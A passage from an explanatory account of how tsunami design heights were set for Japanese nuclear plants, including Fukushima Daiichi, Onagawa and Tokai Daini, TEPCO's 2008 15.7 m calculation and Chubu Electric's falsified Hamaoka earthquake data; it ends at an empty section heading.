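A trial calculation in 2008 gave a flood level of up to 15.7 m at the southern end of the site, above the main ground level. If TEPCO had adopted that result as its design basis, Fukushima Daiichi would have been a wet site and would have needed permanent barriers. The calculation was still under review in March 2011, and the barriers had not been built.

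### The breakwaters and the supposed 5.7 m seawall

In 2002, TEPCO calculated a water level of 5.7 m. Accounts of the accident often give this figure as the height of a seawall that the tsunami overtopped, but there was no 5.7 m seawall.

Breakwaters enclosed the plant's harbour to calm it during typhoons. A drawing in TEPCO's 2017 study of the blackout gives their heights as OP +10 m in the north, +5.5 m in the south and +5 m in the east. In 1965 a typhoon had produced waves of up to 7.94 m near the site, far higher than the design tsunami, and TEPCO told the IAEA that the breakwaters would keep waves inside the harbour below +4 m. The pump strip therefore relied on the breakwaters from the beginning, but only for protection against storms.

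Breakwaters are much less effective against tsunamis than against storm waves because each tsunami wave lasts much longer. A storm wave passes in seconds, and a breakwater can absorb much of its energy before the next one comes. The water in a tsunami may keep rising for many minutes, long enough to fill the harbour through its entrance even if it does not go over the breakwater. At its own plants, Kansai Electric Power, another Japanese utility, uses an offshore breakwater to weaken the wave and an embankment to keep the water off the site.

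The confusion may come partly from translation. TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, published a month after the accident, has a diagram that shows the predicted water level of 5.7 m and labels a breakwater "Seawall" in English. The English version of TEPCO's 2012 report also describes the wave passing over a "seawall" at +10 m, apparently the northern breakwater. TEPCO had relied on the height of the ground, and no barrier on land stood between the sea and the main buildings. The confusion matters because it suggests that the remedy was simply to build a higher wall.

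### Onagawa and Tokai Daini

Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant, about 120 km north of Fukushima Daiichi, was the nuclear plant closest to the epicentre. Tohoku Electric's first tsunami estimate for the site was 2 to 3 m, about as low as TEPCO's, but the company built the plant on ground at +14.8 m.

Sasagawa and Hirata (2012), in *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant*, explain how Tohoku Electric chose the height of the Onagawa site. The company first searched documents and interviewed people at a nearby beach, and estimated the tsunami height at "around 3m". It then set up a committee of nine experts in civil engineering, geophysics and other fields. The committee met between 1968 and 1980 under Masashi Honma, an emeritus professor of the University of Tokyo. The experts noted that the well-known Sanriku tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 had come from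 earthquakes further north. They thought an earthquake to the south, like those they associated with the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, might send a higher wave to Onagawa. They recommended high ground as the main protection and considered a site height of about 15 m enough.

The experts argued well because they considered where a future earthquake might occur as well as how high the water had risen before. But Sasagawa and Hirata worked for Tohoku Electric and were writing after their plant had survived. They also mention that before the company consulted the committee, it had already settled on about 15 m as the most suitable level in a comparative study. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the height was due to the fear of tsunamis.

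For Unit 2, company staff later looked for traces of the 869 tsunami on the Sendai Plain and concluded that the 1611 tsunami had been larger at Onagawa. A simulation of the 1611 tsunami gave a height of 9.1 m, and the company protected the slope below the plant up to 9.7 m. By 2002 the estimate had risen to 13.6 m, only 1.2 m lower than the plant's ground level.

Onagawa's designers also put the important seawater pumps in wells and a building set into the high ground, and channels brought the sea to them. The channels could hold enough water for about 40 minutes if a tsunami drew the sea back below the intakes. Seawater pumps therefore do not have to stand on the shore, but the channels that supply them can also let floodwater in. In 2011 water came up through Unit 2's channel into the basement of its reactor building. According to the National Research Council, it flooded cooling pumps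 and disabled two emergency generators. The remaining generators worked, one external power line survived, and all three reactors reached a safe shutdown within half a day.

Tokai Daini, a single-reactor plant owned by the Japan Atomic Power Company, is further south, in Ibaraki Prefecture. It also relied at first on the height of its ground for protection, but its seawater pumps stood lower than its main buildings. When the prefecture published a new tsunami scenario, the company recalculated the wave height at the plant as 5.72 m above mean sea level, up from 4.86 m. The company then raised the wall around the pumps. The same scenario gave a height of 4.7 m at Fukushima Daiichi, and TEPCO took no action there.

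The IAEA gives the height of the Tokai Daini wall as 7.0 m, and the National Research Council gives it as 6.1 m. Both figures probably describe the same wall measured from different zero levels. The two heights reported for the ground under the main buildings also differ by 0.9 m, with one given as 8.9 m above a local port datum and the other as 8 m above mean sea level.

The tsunami reached 5.4 m at Tokai Daini, above the old estimate but below the new one. Water still disabled the cooling pump of one emergency generator, but the other generators supplied the plant until grid power returned two days later.

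### How much freeboard each plant had

Freeboard is the height of the ground, or of a wall, above the water. An earthquake can reduce it by making the land sink. On 11 March the ground at Fukushima Daiichi sank by about 0.66 m, so the main ground level for Units 1 to 4 was at about +9.34 m when the wave arrived. At Onagawa the land sank by about 1 m.

The table includes Fukushima Daini because it is only 12 km from Fukushima Daiichi. Negative numbers mean the water was higher than the ground. Heights for Tokai Daini are measured from mean sea level and the others from the plants' own datums, which differ by about a centimetre. In the last column, only the figures for Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa allow for the ground sinking.

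| Location | Ground or wall (m) | Tsunami at the shore (m) | Freeboard before sinking (m) | Freeboard after sinking (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi, pump strip | 4.0 | 13.1 | −9.1 | −9.8 |
| Fukushima Daiichi, Units 1–4 | 10.0 | 13.1 | −3.1 | −3.8 |
| Fukushima Daiichi, Units 5–6 | 13.0 | 13.1 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Fukushima Daini, main buildings | 12.0 | 9.1 | +2.9 | – |
| Onagawa, main buildings | 14.8 | 13.0 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
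| Tokai Daini, main buildings | 8.0 | 5.4 | +2.6 | – |
| Tokai Daini, pump wall | 6.1 | 5.4 | +0.7 | – |

The water level at the shore is only a rough guide to flooding further inland. At Fukushima Daini, the main buildings stood nearly 3 m above the water level at the shore, but the wave ran up a road at the southern end and flooded the area around Unit 1. At Fukushima Daiichi, flood marks around Units 1 to 4 were as high as 15.5 m, but TEPCO did not correct these heights for the sinking of the ground. The water depth at the buildings, 1.5 to 5.5 m, needs no correction because the marked walls sank with the ground.

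Onagawa's margin is also less certain than the table suggests. The 13.0 m figure comes from a tide gauge, but the marks on the site were between 13.2 and 14.0 m, and the IAEA's comparison of the plants uses 13.8 m. At 13.8 m, the sunken ground would have had no freeboard. Sasagawa and Hirata report that the tsunami did not reach the safety equipment overland, so the highest marks may have been at the seaward edge.

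TEPCO has defended its choice of ground height by measuring freeboard against the latest design estimates instead of the actual wave. At Fukushima Daiichi, 39% of the main ground's height was above the estimate of 6.1 m, compared with 34% at Tokai Daini and 8% at Onagawa. By this measure, Onagawa had the smallest margin, although it withstood the highest wave of the plants whose main ground stayed dry. The comparison shows that TEPCO's main buildings were not unusually low for the wave it expected. But it leaves out the pumps, which at Fukushima Daiichi stood on ground 2.1 m below the estimate, and it depends on the estimates being accurate.

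### How much was judgement and how much luck

Tohoku Electric had more reason than TEPCO to fear tsunamis. Its Onagawa plant lies on a coast of narrow, V-shaped inlets that amplify them, and places further north had records of water as high as 38 m, so engineers at Onagawa had frequent reminders of the danger. The shore at Fukushima is nearly straight, and its short record looked reassuring because it showed tsunamis of only a few metres.

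The wave at Fukushima Daiichi was also unusually high for that stretch of coast. The fault had slipped especially far in several places, and TEPCO's simulations show waves from areas off Miyagi and Fukushima reaching Fukushima Daiichi almost together and adding up. They coincided much less at Fukushima Daini, where the tsunami was 4 m lower. The Carnegie Endowment instead attributes the reinforcement to waves reflected from the land, an effect it says experts understood and had predicted. The IAEA says that before the accident nobody had realised that waves from different parts of one rupture could combine in this way. The two organisations are describing slightly different effects, which may explain part of their disagreement.

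TEPCO would still have been in trouble without this bad luck. A 9.1 m wave, like the one at Fukushima Daini, would have left the sunken ground at Units 1 to 4 only about 0.2 m above the water and the pump strip nearly 6 m under it.

Onagawa was lucky that the tsunami came when the tide was low. Sasagawa and Hirata's simulation of the event starts with the sea 0.4 m below its mean level. At Onahama the average high tide is nearly 0.8 m above mean sea level. If high tide at Onagawa is similar, a tsunami arriving then would have reached over a metre higher, which is more than the 0.8 m of freeboard in the table. The company no longer relies on the height of the site alone. Yokoyama, Nakagawa and Kanno (2024), in *Tsunami PRA for Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant Unit 2*, report that it has raised its design tsunami to 23.1 m and built a 29 m wall, which makes Onagawa a wet site by the IAEA's definition.

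The two companies' judgement differed most clearly over where to put the pumps. Both began with an estimated tsunami height of about 3 m. Tohoku Electric set its important pumps into ground almost 12 m above that level, while TEPCO put its own on the shore, less than a metre above it.

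## Setting the wave the plant must withstand

Engineers use the estimated height of a tsunami to decide how high to place pumps and which doors to seal, so an underestimate weakens every flood protection at a plant at once. TEPCO raised its estimate for Fukushima Daiichi twice after 1966, but even the last estimate was less than half the height of the 2011 tsunami at the shore.

### From old records to a design height

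Engineers set a design-basis tsunami in five steps:

1. They collect records of past tsunamis from chronicles, tide gauges and flood marks, and sometimes from sand that older waves left on land.
2. They choose source models. A source model is the assumed place, size and movement of the earthquake fault from which they calculate a tsunami.
3. They simulate each tsunami. The fault lifts or lowers the sea floor, the water above moves with it, and a computer calculates how the waves travel to the plant.
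4. They add the tide, because a tsunami may arrive at high water, and a margin for error.
5. They state a height, and designers use it for pumps, doors and walls.

In 1966 TEPCO took only the first and last steps, adopting the 3.122 m that the 1960 tsunami from Chile had reached at Onahama. According to the IAEA, engineers began to simulate tsunamis from fault models only in the mid-1970s.

Fukushima Daiichi's design height included no margin, even for a higher tide. The Chilean tsunami accounted for 2.2 m of it, and the tide for the rest. For later units at Fukushima Daini, TEPCO added the same 2.2 m to the average high tide and got about 3.7 m. At an average high tide, the Chilean tsunami would therefore have exceeded Fukushima Daiichi's design height by more than half a metre, though it would have stayed 0.3 m below the pump strip.

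Off Japan's north-east coast, the Pacific plate slides under Japan along the Japan Trench, causing the region's largest earthquakes. The records showed no large earthquake in the trench off Fukushima and no high tsunami on the shore there. Because both records covered the same few centuries, an event that recurs about once in a thousand years could easily be missing from both, even though the two gaps seemed to confirm each other.

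### The method of 2002

The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002), written by a committee of engineers and researchers, set out a standard procedure usually known as the JSCE method. All Japanese nuclear utilities came to use it.

Engineers following the method first test their simulation on real tsunamis. Wherever a record exists, they divide the recorded height by the calculated one. The geometric mean of these ratios, K, must be between 0.95 and 1.05, so the simulation has to be right on average. Their geometric standard deviation, κ, must be below 1.45, so individual heights can still vary widely from the calculation. For example, if κ is 1.45 and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about a third of the recorded heights will be below 4.1 m or above 8.7 m at places where the calculation gives 6 m.

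The engineers then describe each possible future earthquake as a rectangular fault that slips by the same amount everywhere. Nine numbers define it: two for its horizontal position, three for angles, and one each for depth, length, width and slip. The length L, width W and slip D also determine the size of the earthquake. Multiplied by the stiffness of the rock, μ, they give the seismic moment:

M₀ = μLWD

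The magnitude M follows from the moment in newton metres:

log₁₀ M₀ = 1.5M + 9.1

An earthquake one magnitude unit larger has about 32 times the seismic moment. If the rupture's length, width and slip all grow in proportion, each becomes about 3.2 times as large.

Nobody knows the nine numbers for a future earthquake, so the engineers repeat the simulation many times with different positions, depths and angles. The society calls this a parametric study and recommends keeping the variations "within a reasonable range", for example one standard deviation where past earthquakes provide enough data. The engineers select the case that raises the water most at the plant and add the average high tide. They do the same for the lowest water level, because a retreating sea can leave the cooling intakes dry.

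The last step is to compare the design tsunami with historical ones. It must be higher than every recorded or calculated historical tsunami at the site, and the simulated heights along the neighbouring coast must exceed the records there. The society found that the method gave heights that were, on average, twice those of historical tsunamis.

TEPCO applied the method in 2002 with eight source zones and 145 simulations. The highest wave came from a zone based on a 1938 earthquake off Fukushima, whose magnitude of 7.9 TEPCO rounded up to 8. The result was OP +5.7 m, about 1.8 times the 1966 value and close to the society's average factor of two. In 2009 TEPCO repeated the calculation with the same source models but newer data on the sea floor and the tides, and got +6.1 m.

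Neither result changed the licensed design height, which was still 3.122 m in March 2011. TEPCO had recalculated voluntarily and never formally submitted the results to the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the regulator at the time. The Carnegie Endowment criticises NISA for not reviewing the 2002 analysis even though the new height was above the ground where the seawater pumps stood.

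### Many simulations from a short list of sources

The IAEA's main criticism of the method concerns the second step. Engineers varied the details of each fault, but they worked from a fixed list. The list included the 1938 earthquake off Fukushima Prefecture but no faults further offshore, in the trench, so TEPCO's assessment left out a large earthquake there.

The method also required the largest assumed earthquake in each zone to be at least as strong as the largest historical one, and in practice engineers used the historical maximum. The society reasoned that on coasts with repeated earthquakes, the largest one in each source region "would have already occurred". It did not vary the magnitude directly and expected the variation in other details to cover the uncertainty in magnitude.

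A rough formula in the society's document, meant for screening historical tsunamis, shows how much the magnitude matters. For the Pacific coast, it estimates the greatest local average height H, in metres:

log₁₀ H = 0.5M − 3.3

The formula gives 5.0 m for magnitude 8.0, 8.9 m for 8.5 and 15.8 m for 9.0. It ignores the depth of the sea and the shape of the coast, so its close agreement with both TEPCO's estimate and the actual flood is partly coincidence. But it shows that raising the magnitude from 8 to 9 roughly triples the wave height. The location of the source can matter as much. In its 2008 trial calculation, TEPCO got 15.7 m by moving a source of about magnitude 8.3 into the trench off Fukushima.

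The 145 simulations could show how the wave depended on a fault's depth, angle and position, but only for the faults on the list. More simulations of the same kind would not have shown what a fault outside the list would do. The method looked cautious because TEPCO had tried many cases and taken the worst, but engineers could easily mistake the range of their results for the full range of possible waves.

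The final check against history could not reveal the problem either. It compared the calculated wave with recorded tsunamis, and the society allowed engineers to ignore historical tsunamis that had left no recorded heights near the site. At Fukushima, the short record both left a source out of the calculation and made the check easy to pass, so the check was not independent of the calculation it was meant to test.

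Results from other plants suggest that the simulation itself worked reasonably well. The table compares the IAEA's figures for the 2002 estimates with the heights at the shore in 2011. Heights at Tokai Daini are measured from mean sea level, and those at the other plants from each plant's own datum.

| Plant | JSCE estimate, 2002 (m) | Tsunami, 2011 (m) | Tsunami divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
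| Onagawa | 13.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| Tokai Daini | 4.9 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Fukushima Daini | 5.2 | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 5.7 | 13.1 | 2.3 |

Onagawa is close to the sources of the great tsunamis off the Sanriku coast. Those sources were on the list, and one of them determined the plant's estimate. The two Fukushima plants had no comparable source nearby. Onagawa's estimate was partly right by luck, since the method assumed a much smaller earthquake than the one that struck. But the same method, applied in the same year, was far more accurate where the list included a large source near the plant.

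The IAEA writes that utilities were to apply only the tsunami sources in the guidelines, but the society's own text is somewhat less strict. It sets the historical magnitude as a minimum and allows engineers to introduce a standard fault model for another sea area on a similar basis. A utility could therefore have added a source without abandoning the method, but it would have had to justify a more expensive answer than the accepted one, and no regulator was asking for one.

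The Japan Society of Civil Engineers later took some of the responsibility in the preface to its *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016). The committee chairman, Kyuichi Maruyama, writes that the earlier method used the largest recorded tsunami as its benchmark because the technology was still developing. The committee had assumed that users would add new knowledge as it appeared. Under the new edition, users set the conditions for each case according to current knowledge and the purpose of the design.

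### How to allow for a short record

According to the IAEA, engineers elsewhere had two ways of compensating for gaps in the historical record. One was to assume an earthquake larger than the largest historical one, at the point closest to the site. The other was to use global analogues, meaning earthquakes on similar faults in other parts of the world.

The second approach would have made the greater difference at Fukushima. The earthquakes in Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964 had magnitudes of 9.5 and 9.2, and both happened where one plate slides under another around the Pacific, as at the Japan Trench. The IAEA concludes from this that engineers could have assumed an earthquake above magnitude 9 off Japan. TEPCO based its first design height on the Chilean earthquake, but it used only the water level recorded in Japan, 17,000 km away, and did not consider whether an earthquake of that size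 could happen off Japan.

The effect of enlarging the historical maximum depends on how much engineers add. By the society's rough formula, raising magnitude 8 to 8.3 would give an average wave of about 7 m, and the wave would reach the +10 m ground only at about magnitude 8.6. The 2008 calculation shows that moving the source would have mattered more. The IAEA's claim that either approach would have produced a wave close to the 2008 result is therefore plausible, but for the first approach it depends mainly on the rule about the closest point.

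There are two reasons not to judge the original designers too harshly by this standard. The IAEA guide that sets out these precautions dates from 1979, after all six units had received their permits, although the agency maintains that engineers in other countries were already taking these precautions in the 1960s. Also, before 2011, Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake in the Japan Trench credible, so a utility that assumed one would have gone against expert opinion.

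These excuses are weaker for the 2002 method, because its developers knew about Chile and Alaska and had decades of new research. But the method also had standing abroad. In 2012 the IAEA described it as an example of national practice in an annex to a safety guide, although the annex is not formally part of the standard.

When engineers calculated earthquake shaking, they also considered faults on land, closer to the plant. Including them partly made up for the underestimated earthquake in the trench. Faults on land do not lift the sea floor, so nothing similar corrected the tsunami estimate.

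### Hazard curves and the trial of 2006

A hazard curve gives the yearly chance that a tsunami will exceed each height, which engineers cannot learn from a single design height. Annaka, Satake and colleagues noted in *Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis based on logic-tree approach* (2006) that analysts commonly used such curves for earthquake shaking but rarely for tsunamis. One co-author worked for TEPCO.

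To calculate a point on the curve, analysts estimate how often each source produces an earthquake, and how likely the resulting tsunami is to exceed a given height h at the site. They multiply the two and add up the results for all sources:

yearly rate above h = Σ (yearly rate of earthquake i × chance that its tsunami exceeds h)

For rare events, this rate is almost the same as the yearly chance. If a source causes an earthquake every 500 years on average, and each earthquake has a one-in-five chance of producing a wave above 10 m, the source contributes 1/500 × 1/5, or one such wave every 2,500 years on average. A source left off the list contributes nothing, so a hazard curve can understate the hazard just as a single design height can.

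A hazard curve, by contrast, lets analysts include sources they doubt. They draw a logic tree, in which each branch is one answer to a disputed question, such as whether a large earthquake can happen in a certain part of the trench. They give each branch a weight and calculate a curve for every path through the tree. In *Logic-tree Approach for Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis*, Annaka, Satake and Sakakiyama sent a questionnaire to earthquake and tsunami experts to set the weights on competing hypotheses, then showed the spread of the curves as percentiles, along with the mean.

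TEPCO presented a trial analysis of this kind at a nuclear engineering conference in July 2006. *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* acknowledged that a tsunami might exceed the design height because of uncertainties about tsunamis. For Fukushima Daiichi, the IAEA reports a mean yearly frequency of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ for a tsunami above 10 m, or once in 100,000 to 1,000,000 years.

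TEPCO treated the exercise as a test of a method that the society was still developing, not as a measure of the real frequency of such tsunamis. The IAEA groups the trial with later ones that predicted much higher waves, but this one produced a probability for a height chosen in advance. Taken literally, the result was reassuring. The IAEA describes 10,000 years as the usual recurrence period for extreme natural hazards in nuclear design, and TEPCO's figure implied a period 10 to 100 times longer.

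An invented example shows how much such a figure depends on the weights. Suppose that some experts think large tsunamigenic earthquakes can happen in the trench off Fukushima, and that waves above 10 m then come once in 1,000 years. The others think they cannot, and put the rate from all other sources at once in 1,000,000 years. The mean yearly rate depends on the weight that the first group receives:

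| Weight on the trench hypothesis | Mean yearly rate above 10 m | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 years |
| 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91,000 years |

At a weight of 10%, the minority view accounts for nearly all of the risk. A result near 10⁻⁵ would mean that the analysts were about 99% sure the minority was wrong. Few people would claim that much confidence from a few centuries of records, but the assumption is hard to notice when only the mean is published. Publishing the separate branches makes the weights much easier to challenge.

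### The chance over a plant's lifetime

A yearly chance sounds smaller than the chance over the life of a plant. If the yearly chance is p and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such wave in 40 years is:

1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰

Forty years is a realistic period here, because TEPCO had connected Unit 1 to the grid in November 1970.

| Yearly chance | Average interval | Chance in 40 years |
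|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 years | 3.9% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years | 0.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years | 0.04% |

Estimates made after 2011 are close to the first row. The Carnegie Endowment cites evidence, including deposits from the tsunami of 869, that large tsunamis flooded the region around the plant about once every thousand years. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers notes in its 2016 edition that people have described the 2011 tsunami as a once-in-a-thousand-years event. A frequency of once in a thousand years is at least 100 times as high as TEPCO's trial result.

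The comparison is rough because TEPCO calculated the chance of a wave above 10 m at one site, while the later estimates count large tsunamis across a whole region, some of which may not have reached 10 m at the plant. The thousand-year interval is also based on very few events. If only one in three of the region's large tsunamis exceeded 10 m at the site, the interval there would be 3,000 years and the chance over 40 years about 1.3%. That is still more than 30 times the 40-year chance at an annual frequency of 10⁻⁵.

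The flood itself is some evidence against the lowest estimates. A wave above 10 m within 40 years is about 100 times more likely at a yearly chance of 10⁻³ than at 10⁻⁵. That ratio overstates the evidence somewhat, because people are studying this plant because it flooded, and a very rare event may happen at one of the world's many coastal plants.

A small yearly chance of flooding is also less acceptable when there are many plants. If ten independent sites each had a yearly flooding probability of 10⁻³, the probability that at least one would flood within 40 years would be about 33%, compared with about 4% if the yearly probability were 10⁻⁴. Plants on the same coast are not independent, because one earthquake can send waves to several of them. The expected number of floods would be the same, but they would tend to happen together.

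Since the accident, Japan's regulatory standards have required both developing a "standard tsunami" and referring to its probability of exceedance, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The society's 2016 edition also recommends using probabilistic methods alongside calculations of single scenarios.

### Chubu Electric's manipulation of earthquake data

Stricter rules do not help if a company chooses its data to get the answer it wants. Chubu Electric, Japan's third-largest utility, did this for its Hamaoka plant, on the coast about 200 km west of Tokyo. Experts expect a very large earthquake in the nearby Nankai Trough. After the Fukushima accident, the company shut down all the plant's reactors at the government's request. In 2014 it applied to the Nuclear Regulation Authority for the safety review it needed to restart Unit 4, and in 2015 it did the same for Unit 3.

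The manipulation concerned earthquake shaking, not tsunamis, but it involved a similar task of choosing a design value from many simulations. Chubu Electric told the regulator that it had calculated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and selected the one closest to the average as the "representative wave". According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), employees had actually picked the representative wave first and then selected the other 19 to make it look average.

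Suppose, for example, that an unbiased set of simulations gives an average strength of 1,000 units and the company would prefer 800. Its staff can take a wave of 800, add some slightly weaker and some slightly stronger ones, and present a set whose average is 800. Every simulation may be correct, and a reviewer who checks the calculations and the average will then find no error, because the staff manipulated only the choice of simulations.

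A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments of ground motion and found improper practices in at least 208 of them, including false explanations and concealment. According to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), the committee concluded that the falsification had begun by about 2012, before the company applied for the reviews. Whistleblowers raised concerns in 2019 and 2021, but senior management dismissed them.

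The committee linked the misconduct to pressure over the slow restart. Top management had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the permit, according to Mari Yamaguchi's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (Associated Press, in Japan Today, 2026). A higher design value would probably have meant more work on the plant and a longer delay, so the employees who calculated the hazard had a reason to keep their estimate low.

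Another whistleblower brought the case to light with a tip that led to months of investigation. The regulator suspended its review in December 2025, nearly 12 years after the first application. Chubu Electric disclosed the problem publicly in January 2026.

TEPCO's 2002 estimate was a different kind of failure. TEPCO used a published method that other utilities and NISA also accepted, whereas Chubu Electric's employees misled the regulator about what they had done. But a reviewer would need to ask much the same questions in both cases: who chose the scenarios, whether they chose them before seeing the results, and which ones they left out. Hiding an unfavourable result becomes harder if a utility has to register its selection rule in advance and hand over every simulation it has run. These requirements would not have added the tsunami source missing from TEPCO's estimate, because that needed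 reviewers willing to question the list of sources.

On 14 September 2026, Chubu Electric announced that it would withdraw both applications because of serious doubts about their reliability. President Kingo Hayashi and Chairman Satoru Katsuno said they would resign at the end of the month, although the committee had not linked either of them directly to the manipulation. Hayashi also said in September that the company intended to apply again for both reactors. The company filed the withdrawal documents later that month, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart*. Nippon.com reported a special loss of 380 billion yen in *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026), and in late November it reported the company's proposed reforms in *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

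## Deciding what to do when new evidence points to a larger wave

Between 2002 and 2008, new research gave TEPCO two reasons to think that a tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi could be much higher than the 5.7 m it then used. Neither was conclusive, and the company had to decide how much to change at a running plant while scientists still disagreed. It chose to have the research reviewed first.

### The 2002 assessment

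In July 2002, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body Japan set up after the 1995 Kobe earthquake, published a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench. It concluded that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench between northern Sanriku and the Boso Peninsula near Tokyo, a zone that includes the sea off Fukushima. In a tsunami earthquake, the fault slips slowly at shallow depth and raises a much larger wave than the shaking would suggest. One such earthquake in 1896 sent a wave of up to 38 m onto the Sanriku coast.

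The Headquarters counted three of these earthquakes in about 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, or one every 133 years on average. If they occur at random, the chance of at least one somewhere in the zone within 30 years is:

1 − e^(−30/133) ≈ 20%

Each rupture would be about 200 km long, a quarter of the zone. Any particular stretch would therefore rupture about once every 530 years, which gives a chance of about 6% in 30 years.

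None of the three had clearly happened off Fukushima. The Headquarters assumed that the shallow part of the plate boundary could behave the same way along its whole length, and that a 400-year gap did not show that one stretch was safe. In 2003 it graded its confidence in both the location and the probability as C, on a scale from A down to D.

The Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published its own method a few months before the assessment, and its list of sources included no such earthquake off Fukushima. Utilities could therefore choose between two respectable but conflicting documents. In 2007 the Central Disaster Management Council, which is responsible for national disaster planning, favored the shorter list. According to the IAEA, the Council thought it unclear whether anyone could assume a wave source where no earthquake had happened before. That standard may be sensible for planning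 evacuation along a whole coast, but it is weak for a nuclear plant, whose designers are supposed to consider events that happen only once in 10,000 years.

### The 15.7 m calculation

In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated how the earthquake in the assessment would affect the plant. The Headquarters had not specified a source model, so the engineers took the magnitude-8.3 model of the 1896 earthquake and moved it south to the trench off Fukushima. They followed the society's method for the rest of the procedure.

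The table compares their results with those of a second calculation, this one for the tsunami of 869, and with the height of the 2011 tsunami. All heights are above OP.

| Location | Source from the 2002 assessment (m) | Source for the 869 tsunami (m) | 2011 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps of Units 1–4, ground at +4 m | 8.4–9.3 | 8.7 | 13.1 at the shore |
| Pumps of Units 5–6, ground at +4 m | 10.2 | 9.1–9.2 | 13.1 at the shore |
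| Southern part of the site, ground at +10 m | 15.7 | no flooding | up to 15.5 |
| Northern part of the site, ground at +13 m | 13.7 | no flooding | flooded |

The trial calculations came close to the real tsunami only at the highest point, where the calculated 15.7 m nearly matched the highest flood marks. In front of Units 1 to 4, the calculated wave was about 4 m lower than the real one and would have stayed below the main ground. The water in the calculation came onto the site at its two ends, and this difference later became important in court. Because 15.7 m is so close to the highest flood marks, people often treat it as a correct prediction, and the IAEA writes that the trial calculations differed little from what happened.

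### The tsunami of 869

The Jogan tsunami struck the coast around Sendai in 869. A tsunami carries sand inland and leaves it as a layer in the soil, so centuries later geologists can still map how far the wave reached.

Estimates of the source of the 869 Jogan tsunami moved closer to the plant over time. In 1990 researchers placed it off Sanriku, well to the north. In 2001 another group placed it off Miyagi, the prefecture next to Fukushima, and estimated a wave of 2 to 4 m on the Fukushima coast. In 2008 Kenji Satake and colleagues proposed a fault that ran from off Miyagi to off Fukushima. TEPCO used their model, with a magnitude of 8.4 and a rupture 200 km long and 100 km wide, and calculated a wave of 8.7 to 9.2 m at the plant.

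Satake's group had not settled on a final model, because it lacked deposits from Fukushima and from Ibaraki further south. TEPCO drilled five boreholes near its two plants and found tsunami sand in the two to the north but not in the three to the south. The company concluded that the pattern did not quite fit the model and that more surveys were necessary. The empty boreholes are weak evidence against the model, because water usually travels further inland than the sand it carries, and erosion or farming can remove a thin layer. Deposits therefore give only a minimum for how far a wave reached. The sand in the northern boreholes confirmed that large tsunamis had reached this coast.

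Both calculations showed the pumps flooding, although only one showed water reaching the main buildings. The assessment's source would have put the seafront strip under 4.4 to 6.2 m of water, and the Jogan source under 4.7 to 5.2 m. In either case, the plant would have lost its heat sink and the cooling for ten of its 13 generators. TEPCO used similar simulations for both, so a flaw in them would have affected both results. But the two earthquakes were inferred from different evidence, the assessment's from a count of historical earthquakes along the trench and the Jogan earthquake from sand in the ground.

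Accounts of the accident sometimes confuse the hypothetical earthquake with the historical one. The Carnegie Endowment says the 2008 simulations modeled a repeat of the 869 earthquake, and it faults TEPCO for ignoring a real historical event. According to the IAEA's later account, the 15.7 m estimate came from the assessment's hypothetical earthquake, and simulating the 869 earthquake produced a lower estimate.

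### What TEPCO chose in 2008

The engineers took the 15.7 m result to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the company's nuclear division, in June 2008. They met him again on 31 July. Keeping such a wave off the site would take about four years and cost tens of billions of yen. Muto had three courses open to him:

- Accept the higher estimate and start building sea defences.
- Leave the estimate open and take interim measures, such as sealing doors and cable openings or moving some electrical equipment higher.
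- Ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the sources, and leave the plant as it was until the society answered.

He chose the review, and the utilities made their request to the society in 2009. In August 2010, TEPCO formed a working group to study ways of reducing the impact of a tsunami. The IAEA's account shows that this follow-up took place, although the Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2012 that it seemed not to have. But the IAEA also found that TEPCO took no interim measures against the higher levels. Its 2009 work on the pumps was for a wave of 6.1 m.

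TEPCO had a respectable case for waiting. There was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake in the trench off Fukushima. The society's method was the accepted standard, and other utilities used it. The Central Disaster Management Council had considered the Headquarters' idea and declined to adopt it, and the governments of Fukushima and Ibaraki had left such a source out of their own scenarios. The research on the Jogan tsunami was unfinished, even according to the people doing it. A wall also has to suit the direction and height of a particular wave. If TEPCO had built one for the wrong source, it might have spent four years and a great deal of money protecting the wrong side of the site.

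These reasons are less independent than they look. The society, the Council and the prefectures agreed largely because they all relied on the same few centuries of records. TEPCO also cited scientists' doubts about a magnitude 9 earthquake in the trench, but the calculation that gave 15.7 m assumed a magnitude of only 8.3.

The case for waiting also applies mainly to the wall, whose shape depended on where the next earthquake would strike. Uncertainty about the location hardly justified leaving openings unsealed in switchgear rooms, since water from any direction would do the same damage there. TEPCO and the regulator had already examined how flooding at the plant's main ground level would affect the electrical equipment.

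### The regulator's part

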